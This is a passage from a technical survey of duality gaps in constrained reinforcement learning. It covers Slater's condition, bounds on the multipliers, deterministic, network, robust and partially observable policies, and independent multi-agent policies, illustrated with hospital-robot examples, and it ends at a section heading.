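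with $v(u)=-\infty$ if no policy meets the limits. At the actual limits, $v(d)=P^\star$. (The paper bounds scores from below and shifts those bounds, which comes to the same thing.)

The main step is to show that $v$ is concave. Take two sets of limits $u$ and $u'$, with best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so some policy $\pi_\alpha$ has the measure $\alpha\rho_{\pi_1}+(1-\alpha)\rho_{\pi_2}$. Its costs are the weighted averages of the two policies' costs, so they stay within $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)u'$. Its reward is the weighted average of the two rewards. The best reward under the averaged limits can only be higher, and hence

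$$v(\alpha u+(1-\alpha)u')\;\ge\;\alpha\,v(u)+(1-\alpha)\,v(u').$$

If either set of limits is impossible to meet, the right side is $-\infty$ and the inequality holds trivially.

For the last step, Paternain and colleagues cite a general theorem: if the perturbation function is concave and Slater's condition holds, the gap is zero. Slater's condition is the existence of a policy that keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The reason is easy to see in a drawing of $v$ for a single cost. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and never passes below it. Call the slope of this line $\lambda$. It can't be negative, because looser limits never reduce the best reward. Now take any policy $\pi$, permitted or not. It meets limits equal to its own costs, so $V(\pi)\le v(C(\pi))$, and the line lies above the curve:

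$$V(\pi)\;\le\;v(C(\pi))\;\le\;P^\star+\lambda\,(C(\pi)-d).$$

Moving the last term to the left shows that, for this $\lambda$, the Lagrangian of every policy is at most $P^\star$. So $q(\lambda)\le P^\star$. Weak duality gives $q(\lambda)\ge P^\star$, so the two are equal and the gap is zero. With several costs, a hyperplane replaces the line and $\lambda$ has one component per cost.

In the example with the risky action, $v(u)=u$ for limits between 0 and 1, and $v(u)=1$ for anything looser. The slope at 0.25 is 1, which is the optimal multiplier. In general, the multiplier measures how much more reward a slightly looser limit would allow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies it with the shadow price that economists use for scarce resources.

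### What each premise contributes

Paternain and colleagues assume bounded rewards and costs, a policy that satisfies Slater's condition, and a free choice among all randomized policies.

Boundedness makes the formulas for $V$ and $C_i$ valid. With continuous states, the expected return is an integral over whole trajectories, and the proof exchanges this integral with the infinite sum over time. Boundedness holds automatically in finite problems, but in infinite ones it is stronger than necessary for some purposes. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, allow unbounded rewards, which are common in models of consumption and investment. They require, among other things, that the contribution of the distant future vanish uniformly over all policies. With compact action sets and suitable continuity, an optimal randomized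 policy then exists. The existence of this policy is a separate matter from the duality gap, since nearly optimal policies are enough to prove concavity if no policy attains the maximum in the definition of $v$.

The policy $\pi_\alpha$ is guaranteed to be available because the decision-maker can choose any policy. If the agent with the risky action had to choose it always or never, its best permitted reward would drop to 0. The dual function would stay the same, since the maximum that defines it is reached at $x=0$ or $x=1$, so the gap would be 0.25. Policies that a neural network can represent are also a restricted class, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

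The proof requires only that the attainable combinations of reward and costs form a convex set, and sometimes deterministic policies achieve this. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on such a case. If the state is continuous and no single state has positive probability, deterministic policies can attain every combination that any policy can. Variation in the state can then replace random choice by the policy. For example, a robot whose exact position varies from run to run could take the risky action only when it starts in a certain quarter of the floor. Feinberg and colleagues use the same kind of assumption to show that a deterministic optimal policy exists.

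Slater's condition does different work in finite and infinite problems. The two-action example shows the finite case when the limit changes:

| Limit on average cost | Is some policy strictly below it? | Best permitted reward | Minimum of the dual function | Prices that attain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 only |
| 0 | No | 0 | 0 | Every price from 1 upwards |
| −0.1 | No | No permitted policy | None, it falls without bound | None |

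At a limit of 0, the safe action is permitted but no policy is strictly below the limit. The gap is still zero, but the optimal Lagrange multipliers no longer have an upper bound, because a multiplier of a million is now as good as a multiplier of 1.

In infinite problems, a duality gap can arise when Slater's condition fails. Suppose an agent chooses a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, with cost $a$ and a reward of 1 if it moves. If the cost limit is 0, the agent must stand still, so $P^\star=0$. But for any multiplier $\lambda$, the agent can move slowly enough to make the penalty $\lambda a$ negligible, so $q(\lambda)=1$ and the gap is 1. The rewards are bounded and the agent may randomize, and the only assumption that fails is Slater's condition. If the limit is 0.01 instead, the condition holds and both optimal values are 1.

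The jump in the reward at speed 0 causes the problem, and the continuity assumptions of Feinberg and colleagues would exclude such a jump. If the reward is $\sqrt a$ and the constraint limit is 0, the dual function is $1/(4\lambda)$ for multipliers $\lambda \ge 1/2$. This approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows, so there is no gap, but no finite $\lambda$ attains that value. A primal-dual method would therefore keep raising the multiplier forever.

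### How Slater's condition bounds the multipliers

Suppose that a policy $\bar\pi$ keeps every cost at least $\xi$ below its limit. At the optimal prices $\lambda^\star$, its Lagrangian value cannot exceed the dual function, which equals $P^\star$. Therefore $V(\bar\pi)+\xi\sum_i\lambda_i^\star\le P^\star$, and

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^\star\;\le\;\frac{P^\star-V(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the delivery robot at the depot, the long route earns a reward of 6 and stays 0.1 below the limit, and the best permitted reward is 7. The bound is $(7-6)/0.1=10$, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier found earlier. In the two-action example, the safe action gives a bound of $(0.25-0)/0.25=1$, which also equals the optimal multiplier.

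Algorithm designers use the bound to cap the multiplier during training. In practice they know neither $P^\star$ nor the best choice of $\bar\pi$, so the cap is much looser than the bound. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* keeps the multiplier between 0 and $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ when rewards per step lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=0.1$, the cap is 2,000.

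The factor of 2 lets the convergence proof turn an error in the combined score into a bound on the violation. With a single cost, the straight line in the proof shows that a policy can gain at most $\lambda^\star$ of extra reward for each unit by which it exceeds the limit. If the penalty $K$ per unit of excess is at least $2\lambda^\star$, it outweighs that gain by at least $K/2$ per unit. So if a policy's loss of reward plus its penalty is at most $\delta$, the policy exceeds the limit by at most $2\delta/K$.

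In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) describe this control of the multiplier as the standard use of Slater's condition in primal-dual analyses. An outer learner in their problem keeps changing the reward and the constraint, so they assume a single Slater margin that holds for every version of the problem, which lets them use the same cap on the multiplier throughout.

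The margin also bounds how much reward can be lost by tightening the limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies one agent that cannot see the full state. It replaces the agent's problem with a finite CMDP whose states are windows of recent observations and actions. This changes the costs slightly, and tightening the limit can compensate. The resulting loss of reward is bounded by an expression with $(1-\gamma)\xi$ in the denominator, so the guarantee is weak when the margin is small or the horizon is long.

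In these finite, discounted problems, the bound on the multiplier depends on Slater's condition, but the zero gap does not. Zaccaria and colleagues and *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* each state both results in one lemma under that condition, so readers can easily conclude, wrongly, that the zero gap depends on it too.

### Long-run averages

Communication networks run for so long that engineers often care about the average per step rather than a discounted sum. Without discounting, a finite problem can lose the convexity that the proof depends on. Suppose a robot starts in ward A and at each step either stays in its ward or moves to the other one. It can spend all its time in A by never moving, or, in the long run, all its time in B by moving once and then staying. Averaging these two occupancy measures gives half the time in each ward and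 no time spent moving. No policy based only on the current ward achieves this average, although one that moves with probability 0.001 per step comes close.

Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, proved that the gap is still zero for weakly communicating average-reward problems. "Weakly communicating" means, roughly, that some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The average-reward version of the flow equations again describes a convex set with flat sides and corners. Policies can attain every point in this set except some boundary points that aren't corners. The missing points don't change the best permitted reward, since policies can come arbitrarily close to it. They don't change the dual function either, since a linear objective has a maximum at a corner. The primal and dual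 problems therefore have the same optimal values as a linear program and its dual, which are equal. The theorem requires only that some policy meets the constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses it in this form and introduces Slater's condition afterwards, to bound the multiplier.

Yu and colleagues leave open what happens in multichain problems, where the agent can become trapped in one of several separate groups of states. Their theorem also covers only one constraint, and the two-ward example shows that a second can matter. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step in ward B, its long-run share of moves must be zero, and it may spend at most half its time in B. Among policies based only on the current ward, the constraints then permit only staying in A forever, which earns 0. The dual problem has the value 0.5, because the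 Lagrange multipliers give the same result whether or not a policy can attain the missing midpoint. If the hospital allows even a small positive share of moves, Slater's condition holds and the gap closes.

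## Changes to the single-agent problem that open a gap

The zero-gap proof relies on three conditions: the agent can choose any randomized policy, there is a single transition law, and the agent can observe the state. If any one of these fails, even a single-agent problem can have a positive gap.

### Deterministic policies

A hospital may want a robot that always does the same thing in the same situation, because such a robot is easier to test. In the example with the risky and the safe action, this restriction lowers the best permitted reward from 0.25 to 0 but leaves the dual value at 0.25. Under the same restriction, the delivery robot at the depot must always take the long way and earns 6, compared with a dual value of 7.

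Restricting a finite problem to deterministic policies does not change the dual value, because some deterministic policy always maximizes the Lagrangian at fixed multipliers. The duality gap therefore equals the reward that randomization would add.

Memory can sometimes replace randomness. At $\gamma=0.5$, the second step of a run has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma=0.25$. An agent that counts its steps and takes the risky action only on the second one has an average reward and cost of exactly 0.25, which closes the gap.

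Finding the best deterministic policy is also much harder than finding the best randomized one. Suppose a robot passes 50 rooms, each with its own reward and expected number of collisions, and decides at each one whether to go in. Choosing the best set of rooms within a collision budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. With randomization the problem is easy. The robot ranks the rooms by reward per expected collision, enters them in that order until the next one would exceed the budget, and enters that one with whatever probability still fits. Skipping that last room gives a deterministic policy within the budget, so the gap here is at most that room's reward.

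*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) credits Feinberg with the general hardness proof and adds that the Lagrangian approach doesn't work for deterministic policies. But *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proved that an algorithm can find near-optimal deterministic policies under expected-cost limits in polynomial time, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

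Restricting the agent to deterministic policies does not lower the best achievable return in the continuous problems described earlier, where variation in the state replaces random choice. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) proved this for discounted problems with bounded rewards in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*.

### Policies that a network can represent

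A parametrization turns a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, into a policy $\pi_\theta$. Paternain and colleagues call it $\varepsilon$-universal if for every policy $\pi$ there is some $\theta$ with

$$\max_s\int\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big|\,da\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

With finitely many actions, the integral is a sum. If the ideal probabilities in some state are 0.25 and 0.75 and the network can only produce 0.255 and 0.745, the difference in that state is 0.01.

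Small errors in each action add up over a run. Let $e_t$ be the total difference between the two policies' state-action distributions at time $t$. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the difference it inherits, so $e_t\le(t+1)\varepsilon$. Averaging over time with the discount weights gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big|\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\varepsilon\;=\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

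At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $100\varepsilon$. Two occupancy measures differ by at most 2, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.02.

A bound on the gap follows. Let rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, and multiply all values and limits by $1-\gamma$ so that they are averages per step. If $D^\star_\theta$ is the dual value over the policies that the network can represent, then

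$$P^\star\;\ge\;D^\star_\theta\;\ge\;P^\star-\big(1+\|\lambda^\star_\varepsilon\|_1\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $P^\star$ is still the best permitted reward over all policies, and $\|\lambda^\star_\varepsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers after every limit has become stricter by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same margin bounds the gap among the network's own policies. To see this, take the best policy for the stricter limits and replace it with the nearest one that the network can represent. The replacement still meets the original limits, and its reward is below $P^\star$ by no more than the margin.

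The 2019 paper states this bound for discounted sums, but its proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the step from occupancy measures to values. The denominator for discounted sums should be $(1-\gamma)^2$, which gives $10{,}000\varepsilon$ instead of $100\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a multiplier of 1, the possible loss per step is 0.2, out of a maximum reward of 1. With a multiplier of 10, the possible loss is 1.1, which exceeds the maximum reward and makes the bound uninformative.

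Many common networks aren't $\varepsilon$-universal for any useful $\varepsilon$. Paternain and colleagues concede that a network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes the variance. A robot with such a network cannot pass a pillar on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, because a bell curve centred between the two options sends it into the pillar. In their grid world with two bridges, Paternain and colleagues also made the policy coarser by grouping cells and requiring the agent to behave the same way throughout each group. The duality gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent learned no successful policy.

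Even if the duality gap is zero, so that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, training may reach neither. To prove convergence, Paternain and colleagues assume that for every multiplier the learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian value is within some $\delta$ of the best. The Lagrangian isn't concave in the network's weights, so $\delta$ may be large. At the two junctions, for example, the robot reaches the pharmacy with probability $xy$. The best choice is $x=y=1$, but gradient ascent that starts at $x=y=0$ never moves, because the slope of $xy$ is zero there.

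The convergence bound is also loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs of up to 1 per step, an optimal multiplier of 10 and a starting multiplier of 0, the theorem allows for up to 250,000 multiplier updates to bring the dual value within 2 (plus $\delta$) of its minimum. For comparison, discounted rewards go up to 100. Each update involves solving a reinforcement learning problem. The theorem bounds only the value of the dual function, so it doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limits.

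### Uncertain transitions

A designer who doesn't trust the simulator can specify a set of possible transition laws and have the agent maximize its worst-case reward over that set while keeping its worst-case cost within the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example of this robust constrained problem with a positive duality gap.

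The agent starts at home and earns 1 for each step it spends there. At home, it either stays or tries to leave, and an attempt succeeds with probability $\beta$. After one step away it always returns. The constraint is a lower bound: the expected discounted number of steps away must be at least $b$. If the agent tries to leave with probability $x$, its discounted time away is $\gamma\beta x$ times its discounted time at home, and the two add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. So

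$$\text{time at home}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma\beta x)},\qquad \text{time away}=\frac{\gamma\beta x}{(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma\beta x)}.$$

Now let $\gamma=1/2$ and suppose that the designer only knows that $\beta$ lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The worst case for the reward is $\beta=3/4$, because the agent then leaves home most often. The worst case for the constraint is $\beta=1/4$. The worst-case reward $R$ and the worst-case time away $G$ are therefore

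$$R=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad G=\frac{2x}{8+x},\qquad\text{and eliminating } x \text{ gives}\qquad R=\frac{3}{1+G}-1.$$

This curve is convex, whereas the zero-gap proof requires a concave one. It runs from $R=2$ at $G=0$ to $R=16/11$ at $G=2/9$ and lies below the straight line between these points. For any multiplier, the Lagrangian $R+\lambda(G-b)$ is largest at one end of the curve, so the dual value is the height of the straight line at $b$. If $b=1/9$, halfway between the two endpoint values of $G$, the dual value is $19/11\approx1.727$. The best permitted policy has $x=8/17$ and gives $R=1.7$, so the gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027.

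Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of $21/22$, but they calculate it for $b=1$. No policy can meet that requirement, because the worst-case time away is never more than $2/9$, and their formula gives a probability of 8 for leaving. The theorem still holds after the correction, but with a smaller gap.

If the designer knows $\beta$ exactly, reward and time away come from the same transition law and add up to 2. The curve is then a straight line and the gap is zero. With $b=1/9$, the gap shrinks as the range of $\beta$ narrows:

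| Possible values of $\beta$ | Best permitted reward | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.7000 | 1.7273 | 0.0273 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.8378 | 1.8462 | 0.0083 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.8659 | 1.8695 | 0.0037 |
| 0.5 exactly | 1.8889 | 1.8889 | 0 |

The agent can also close the gap by tossing a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies. If it tries to leave at every opportunity on heads and never on tails, its worst-case time away is $1/9$ and its worst-case reward is $19/11$, the dual value. A memoryless policy can match any such mixture in an ordinary CMDP, but no memoryless policy can match this one here. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of strong duality for robust problems in which the agent similarly draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round, but they object that this changes the usual class of policies.

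Their own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), uses no multipliers. It adapts an earlier algorithm, CRPO, and estimates the policy's worst-case reward and costs at every iteration. When a cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, RRPO updates the policy only to reduce that cost. When the costs are acceptable but the reward is too far below a recorded target, it updates the policy only to raise the reward. Otherwise, it stores the policy and makes that policy's reward the new target. The published pseudocode doesn't change the policy in this last case, whereas CRPO would keep raising the reward.

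After $T$ iterations, the guarantee bounds the loss of reward by a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest distance between any two transition laws in the set. The bound on constraint violation has the same form, so neither error is guaranteed to vanish with more training. Ma and colleagues added the $c$ term after a public review discussion exposed a mistake in the first version. In the table above, the duality gap also shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty, so this guarantee alone doesn't show that RRPO does better than a primal-dual method. Ma and colleagues also note that primal-dual methods may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive.

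The experiments are only partly about duality. In a grid world whose floor became slippery after training, RRPO had learned a longer, safe path, while CRPO had learned the shortest one. In a car simulation with stronger gravity than in training, RRPO broke a speed limit less often. Both tests compare a robust method with a non-robust one, so they mainly show the benefit of planning for the worst case. A third test, in which a simulated robot ran under an energy limit, included a robust primal-dual method, and RRPO earned more reward within the limit.

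An efficient, exact method for all robust constrained problems is unlikely to exist. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proved that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even when the set of transition laws is finite and the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard.

### An agent that cannot see the whole state

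Suppose that the two junctions on the way to the pharmacy look the same to the robot's camera, and that the robot chooses each turn from its latest image alone. It must then turn left with the same probability $x$ at both. Suppose also that turning left at the first junction causes one collision, turning left at both earns a reward of 1, and the limit is 0.5 expected collisions, without discounting. The expected number of collisions is $x$ and the expected reward is $x^2$, so the highest expected reward within the limit is 0.25, at $x=0.5$. The Lagrangian $x^2-\lambda(x-0.5)$ is largest at $x=0$ or $x=1$. This maximum is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 0.5, so the dual value is 0.5 and the duality gap is 0.25.

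If the robot remembers its last turn, it can tell the junctions apart. It then turns left with probability 0.5 at the first junction and always at the second, which earns 0.5 and closes the gap. In general, the whole history of observations and actions can serve as the state, but the number of possible histories has no limit. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore keep only a window of the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations.

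For each window, they calculate a belief, which is the probability of each true state given the window's contents. They average rewards and costs over this belief to get the window's reward and cost for each action. The belief also determines the probabilities of the next observation, and so of the next window. The result is a finite CMDP, so the constrained problem is again a linear program and the duality gap is zero.

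The zero gap applies exactly only to this approximate model, since a window discards whatever the robot saw earlier. Zaccaria and colleagues bound the error under an assumption called filter stability: whenever two beliefs are updated with the same action and observation, the distance between them shrinks by a factor of at most $1-\kappa$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Old information then fades, and the expected reward or cost of a window-based policy differs between the two models by at most

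$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because a wrong prediction of the next observation can affect all later rewards, and the other because such errors can occur at every step. The assumption fails for a robot that learns only at the start which of two identical-looking wards needs a delivery, because any fixed window eventually no longer includes that information.

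To ensure that a policy from the approximate model meets the original limit, the designer can lower the limit in that model by $\delta(l)$. The analysis then requires that some policy stay more than $2\delta(l)$ below the original limit. With a limit of 0.2 expected collisions, no policy can be more than 0.2 below it, so $\delta(l)$ must be less than 0.1. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.5$, this takes a window of 18 actions. Zaccaria and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 49 cells with five possible observations and four actions, where there are more than $10^{24}$ windows of that length. The bound covers the worst case, so shorter windows may be enough in practice. In the grid experiments, lengthening the window reduced the remaining errors in both reward and cost.

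## Why agents that act independently can face a gap

The robot that couldn't tell two junctions apart had to turn with the same probability at both, which created a duality gap. Agents that choose their actions separately face a related restriction, because the probability of each joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. Chen and colleagues proved that this restriction alone can make the duality gap positive, even when every agent sees the full state and may randomize. (The conference proceedings list their paper under a different title, *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.) Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues found that strong duality also fails in constrained Markov potential games, where a single function measures what each agent gains by changing its own policy.

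Chen and colleagues use safety scores with lower bounds. Let $G_k(\pi)$ be the expected discounted value of the $k$-th score and $b_k$ its threshold. The constraint is $G_k(\pi)\ge b_k$, and the Lagrangian is $V(\pi)+\sum_k\lambda_k(G_k(\pi)-b_k)$.

### What independence adds to the linear program

If one controller picks the joint action, the constrained problem is a linear program in the occupancy measure $\rho$. Independent agents need a further condition. Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's. For every state, joint action and agent,

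$$\rho(s,a)\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')=\Big[\sum_{a_i'}\rho\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big)\Big]\Big[\sum_{a_{-i}'}\rho\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i}')\big)\Big].$$

Dividing both sides by the square of the state's total share gives $\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(a_i\mid s)\,\pi(a_{-i}\mid s)$, so agent $i$'s choice is independent of the others'. The equations are quadratic because each side multiplies unknowns. Chen and colleagues proved that the linear program with these equations added is equivalent to the team's problem over product policies.

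With one state and two agents that each choose 0 or 1, the equations reduce to $\rho_{00}\rho_{11}=\rho_{01}\rho_{10}$. Always playing $(0,0)$ and always playing $(1,1)$ both satisfy this, since both sides are zero. But the average of the two measures has $\rho_{00}=\rho_{11}=1/2$, so the left side is 1/4 while the right side is 0. The attainable set is therefore not convex, so the single-agent proof, which relies on convexity, does not apply.

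When agents face constraints but don't have to act independently, the problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Requiring independence causes no difficulty if there are no constraints, because the team can use a deterministic policy, which ordinary value iteration finds. When the agents face constraints and must also act independently, Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm, and they cite an argument that problems of this form are probably NP-complete.

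A short construction, not in their paper, confirms that the problem is NP-hard even with two agents and a single step. Each agent chooses a node of a graph, and the team earns 1 if an edge joins the two nodes. For every node, a limit prevents agent 1 from choosing it with a higher probability than agent 2 does. Each agent's probabilities add up to 1, so these limits force both agents to use the same distribution. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the best expected reward is then $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest set of nodes that are all joined to each other. Finding $k$ is the maximum clique problem, which is NP-hard. The construction uses one limit per node, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is with only one or two limits.

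### The gap equals the reward lost to independence

Chen and colleagues also give an exact test: the gap is positive if and only if no optimal joint policy is a product policy. To prove it, hold the multipliers fixed. What remains is a team problem without limits, where the best product policy does as well as the best joint policy. The dual function is therefore the same for both classes, and so is its minimum. Over joint policies the team is a single decision-maker, so there is no gap. Together,

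$$D^\star_{\text{product}}=D^\star_{\text{joint}}=P^\star_{\text{joint}}\;\ge\;P^\star_{\text{product}}.$$

The gap over product policies is thus $P^\star_{\text{joint}}-P^\star_{\text{product}}$, the reward the team loses because its members draw their actions independently. It is zero exactly when some product policy satisfies the constraints and achieves as much reward as the best joint policy that satisfies them.

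The test is especially easy to apply when there is only one limit, because some optimal joint policy then randomizes in at most one state, between two joint actions. If the two joint actions differ in only one agent's action, that agent can randomize alone while the others act deterministically, so the policy is a product policy and the gap is zero. A gap can therefore arise only when two or more agents have to switch actions together.

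### Two wards that each need a minimum of service

The example in the paper has one state, two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. Suppose two robots carry beds together, and each robot chooses ward A (action 0) or ward B (action 1) at every step. A bed arrives only if both choose the same ward.

| Joint action | Reward | Score for ward A | Score for ward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
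| $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A score of 1 at every step adds up to 2 after discounting. Both thresholds are 1/8, so each ward must receive beds in at least 1/16 of the discounted time.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two robots choose ward A, the same at every step. Their problem is

$$\max_{p,q}\;2pq+2(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq\ge\tfrac18,\quad 2(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac18.$$

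For a given sum $p+q$, the reward is highest when $p=q$, because $pq$ is then largest. With $p=q$, the reward is $2-4p(1-p)$, which grows as $p$ moves away from 1/2. The thresholds keep $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4, so the highest reward is 5/4, reached at either limit. At $p=1/4$, the robots meet in ward A 1/16 of the time and in ward B 9/16 of the time. The remaining 3/8 of the time, they go to different wards and deliver nothing.

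For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is largest when both robots always go to the ward with the higher multiplier, so the dual function is

$$q(\lambda)=2+2\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)-\tfrac18(\lambda_1+\lambda_2).$$

Its minimum is 2, at $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0$. The duality gap is $2-5/4=3/4$. The optimal multipliers are zero because a joint policy can serve both wards without losing a bed, so the thresholds do not reduce the reward it can achieve.

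For independent robots, even a very low threshold is expensive. If both thresholds are $b\le 1/2$, the same calculation gives a gap of $2\sqrt{2b}-2b$.

| Threshold for each ward | Best reward with independent robots | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.74 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | No permitted policy | 2 | Not finite |

A threshold of 0.01 requires the robots to meet in each ward only 0.5% of the time, but independent robots lose 13% of their reward by satisfying it. To meet that often in the less popular ward, each has to go there about 7% of the time, and most of those trips don't lead to a meeting.

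These scores measure service more than safety, but a single limit on harm can have the same effect. In a two-agent version of the earlier example with a risky and a safe action, the average cost limit is 0.25 per step. The agents receive a reward of 1 only if both take the risky action at the same step, and they incur a cost of 1 whenever at least one of them takes it. Under a joint policy, both can take it together a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.25 per step. If they act independently, their best choice is to share the risk equally, each taking the risky action with probability $1-\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.134$. Their average reward is then only 0.018 per step.

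### How the primal-dual method behaves on the example

Chen and colleagues ran the primal-dual method on the two-ward example, starting with multipliers of zero and a step size of 0.1. The wards tie at first, and the implementation sends both robots to A. Ward B then misses its threshold by 1/8, so its multiplier rises to 0.0125, while the multiplier for A stays at zero. Ward B is now the better choice, so both robots go there. In the next update, the multiplier for A rises to 0.0125 and the one for B falls to zero, so the robots return to A and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

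Each policy in the cycle leaves one ward without beds. A smaller step size doesn't help, because for any pair of multipliers, only "always A" or "always B" can maximize the Lagrangian, so the best permitted policy, $p=q=1/4$, is never a maximizer.

### A coin that both robots see

The two policies in this cycle solve the problem if the robots can agree on when to use each. Suppose both robots see the same fair coin flip before every run, and go to ward A throughout the run on heads and to ward B on tails. They always meet, so the expected reward is 2. Each ward's expected score is 1, well above 1/8, and this closes the gap.

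The team can remove the gap by drawing one deterministic joint policy at random before each run and telling every agent the result. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this remedy, but it works for every finite discounted problem with limits on expected costs. Any joint policy has the same occupancy measure as some lottery over deterministic policies, and each deterministic policy splits into separate policies for the agents. A linear program gives the lottery's probabilities, with one constraint per limit and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so with $m$ limits a lottery over at most $m+1$ policies is enough.

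The robots don't have to communicate during a run. They could start with the same random number generator and seed, and use the first number for run 1, the second for run 2 and so on. This fails if one robot restarts and loses track of the run number. The limits also hold only on average over the coin flips, since in each run one ward gets nothing.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, encounter the same problem in a setting without cost limits. They train a central model to imitate joint behaviour in recorded data, then train separate actors to imitate the model. Independent actors generally can't reproduce behaviour in which the agents' choices are correlated, and Lee and colleagues call the remaining mismatch the product-projection gap. To study it, they test a variant in which the whole team shares part of each actor's random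 input, so the actors can coordinate on one pattern of behaviour without exchanging observations or actions.

### Taking turns

The robots don't need a coin if they can count steps. They can both go to ward A at the first step and to ward B at every later step. Ward A's score is then 1, and ward B's is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$. The robots meet at every step, so the reward is 2. This policy is deterministic, and each robot follows its part independently.

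The paper's gap of 3/4 depends on policies being stationary, meaning that they use the same probabilities whenever the state is the same. Chen and colleagues define policies this way, as is usual for CMDPs. The restriction is harmless for a single decision-maker, because the flow equations also cover policies with memory. But it matters for independent agents, because without it they could replace shared randomness with a step counter that they all see.

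The robots cannot take turns if a run consists of a single joint decision. If each ward must be served with probability at least 1/16, independent robots then meet with probability at most 5/8, compared with 1 under a joint policy. Only a signal from outside the run can close this gap. With more than one step, the schedule above gives ward B a share $\gamma$ of the discounted time and ward A the remaining $1-\gamma$, so both wards meet the 1/16 requirement for any $\gamma$ from 1/16 to 15/16. At higher discount factors, the robots can stay in ward A for more steps before they switch.

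Even in a long run, two robots can't take turns on a decision that comes only once, such as which route to take from the depot. They also can't take turns reliably if their clocks disagree.

If the robots remember each other's actions, they can use the first step as a shared coin flip. Each robot picks either ward with probability 1/2, so they meet half of the time, and they can treat "met" as heads and "missed" as tails for the rest of the run. In the example this earns 1.5, which is more than 5/4 but less than they would earn with a coin supplied from outside, because the first step is wasted.

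*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) presents a related idea. Each agent's policy takes the current multiplier as an extra input, and the dual update continues while the agents act, so their behaviour can change as the multiplier changes. The method assumes that, for a given multiplier, the problem splits into a separate one for each agent. The two-ward example doesn't split this way, because the value of one robot's choice depends on the other's.

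### Larger networks do not help

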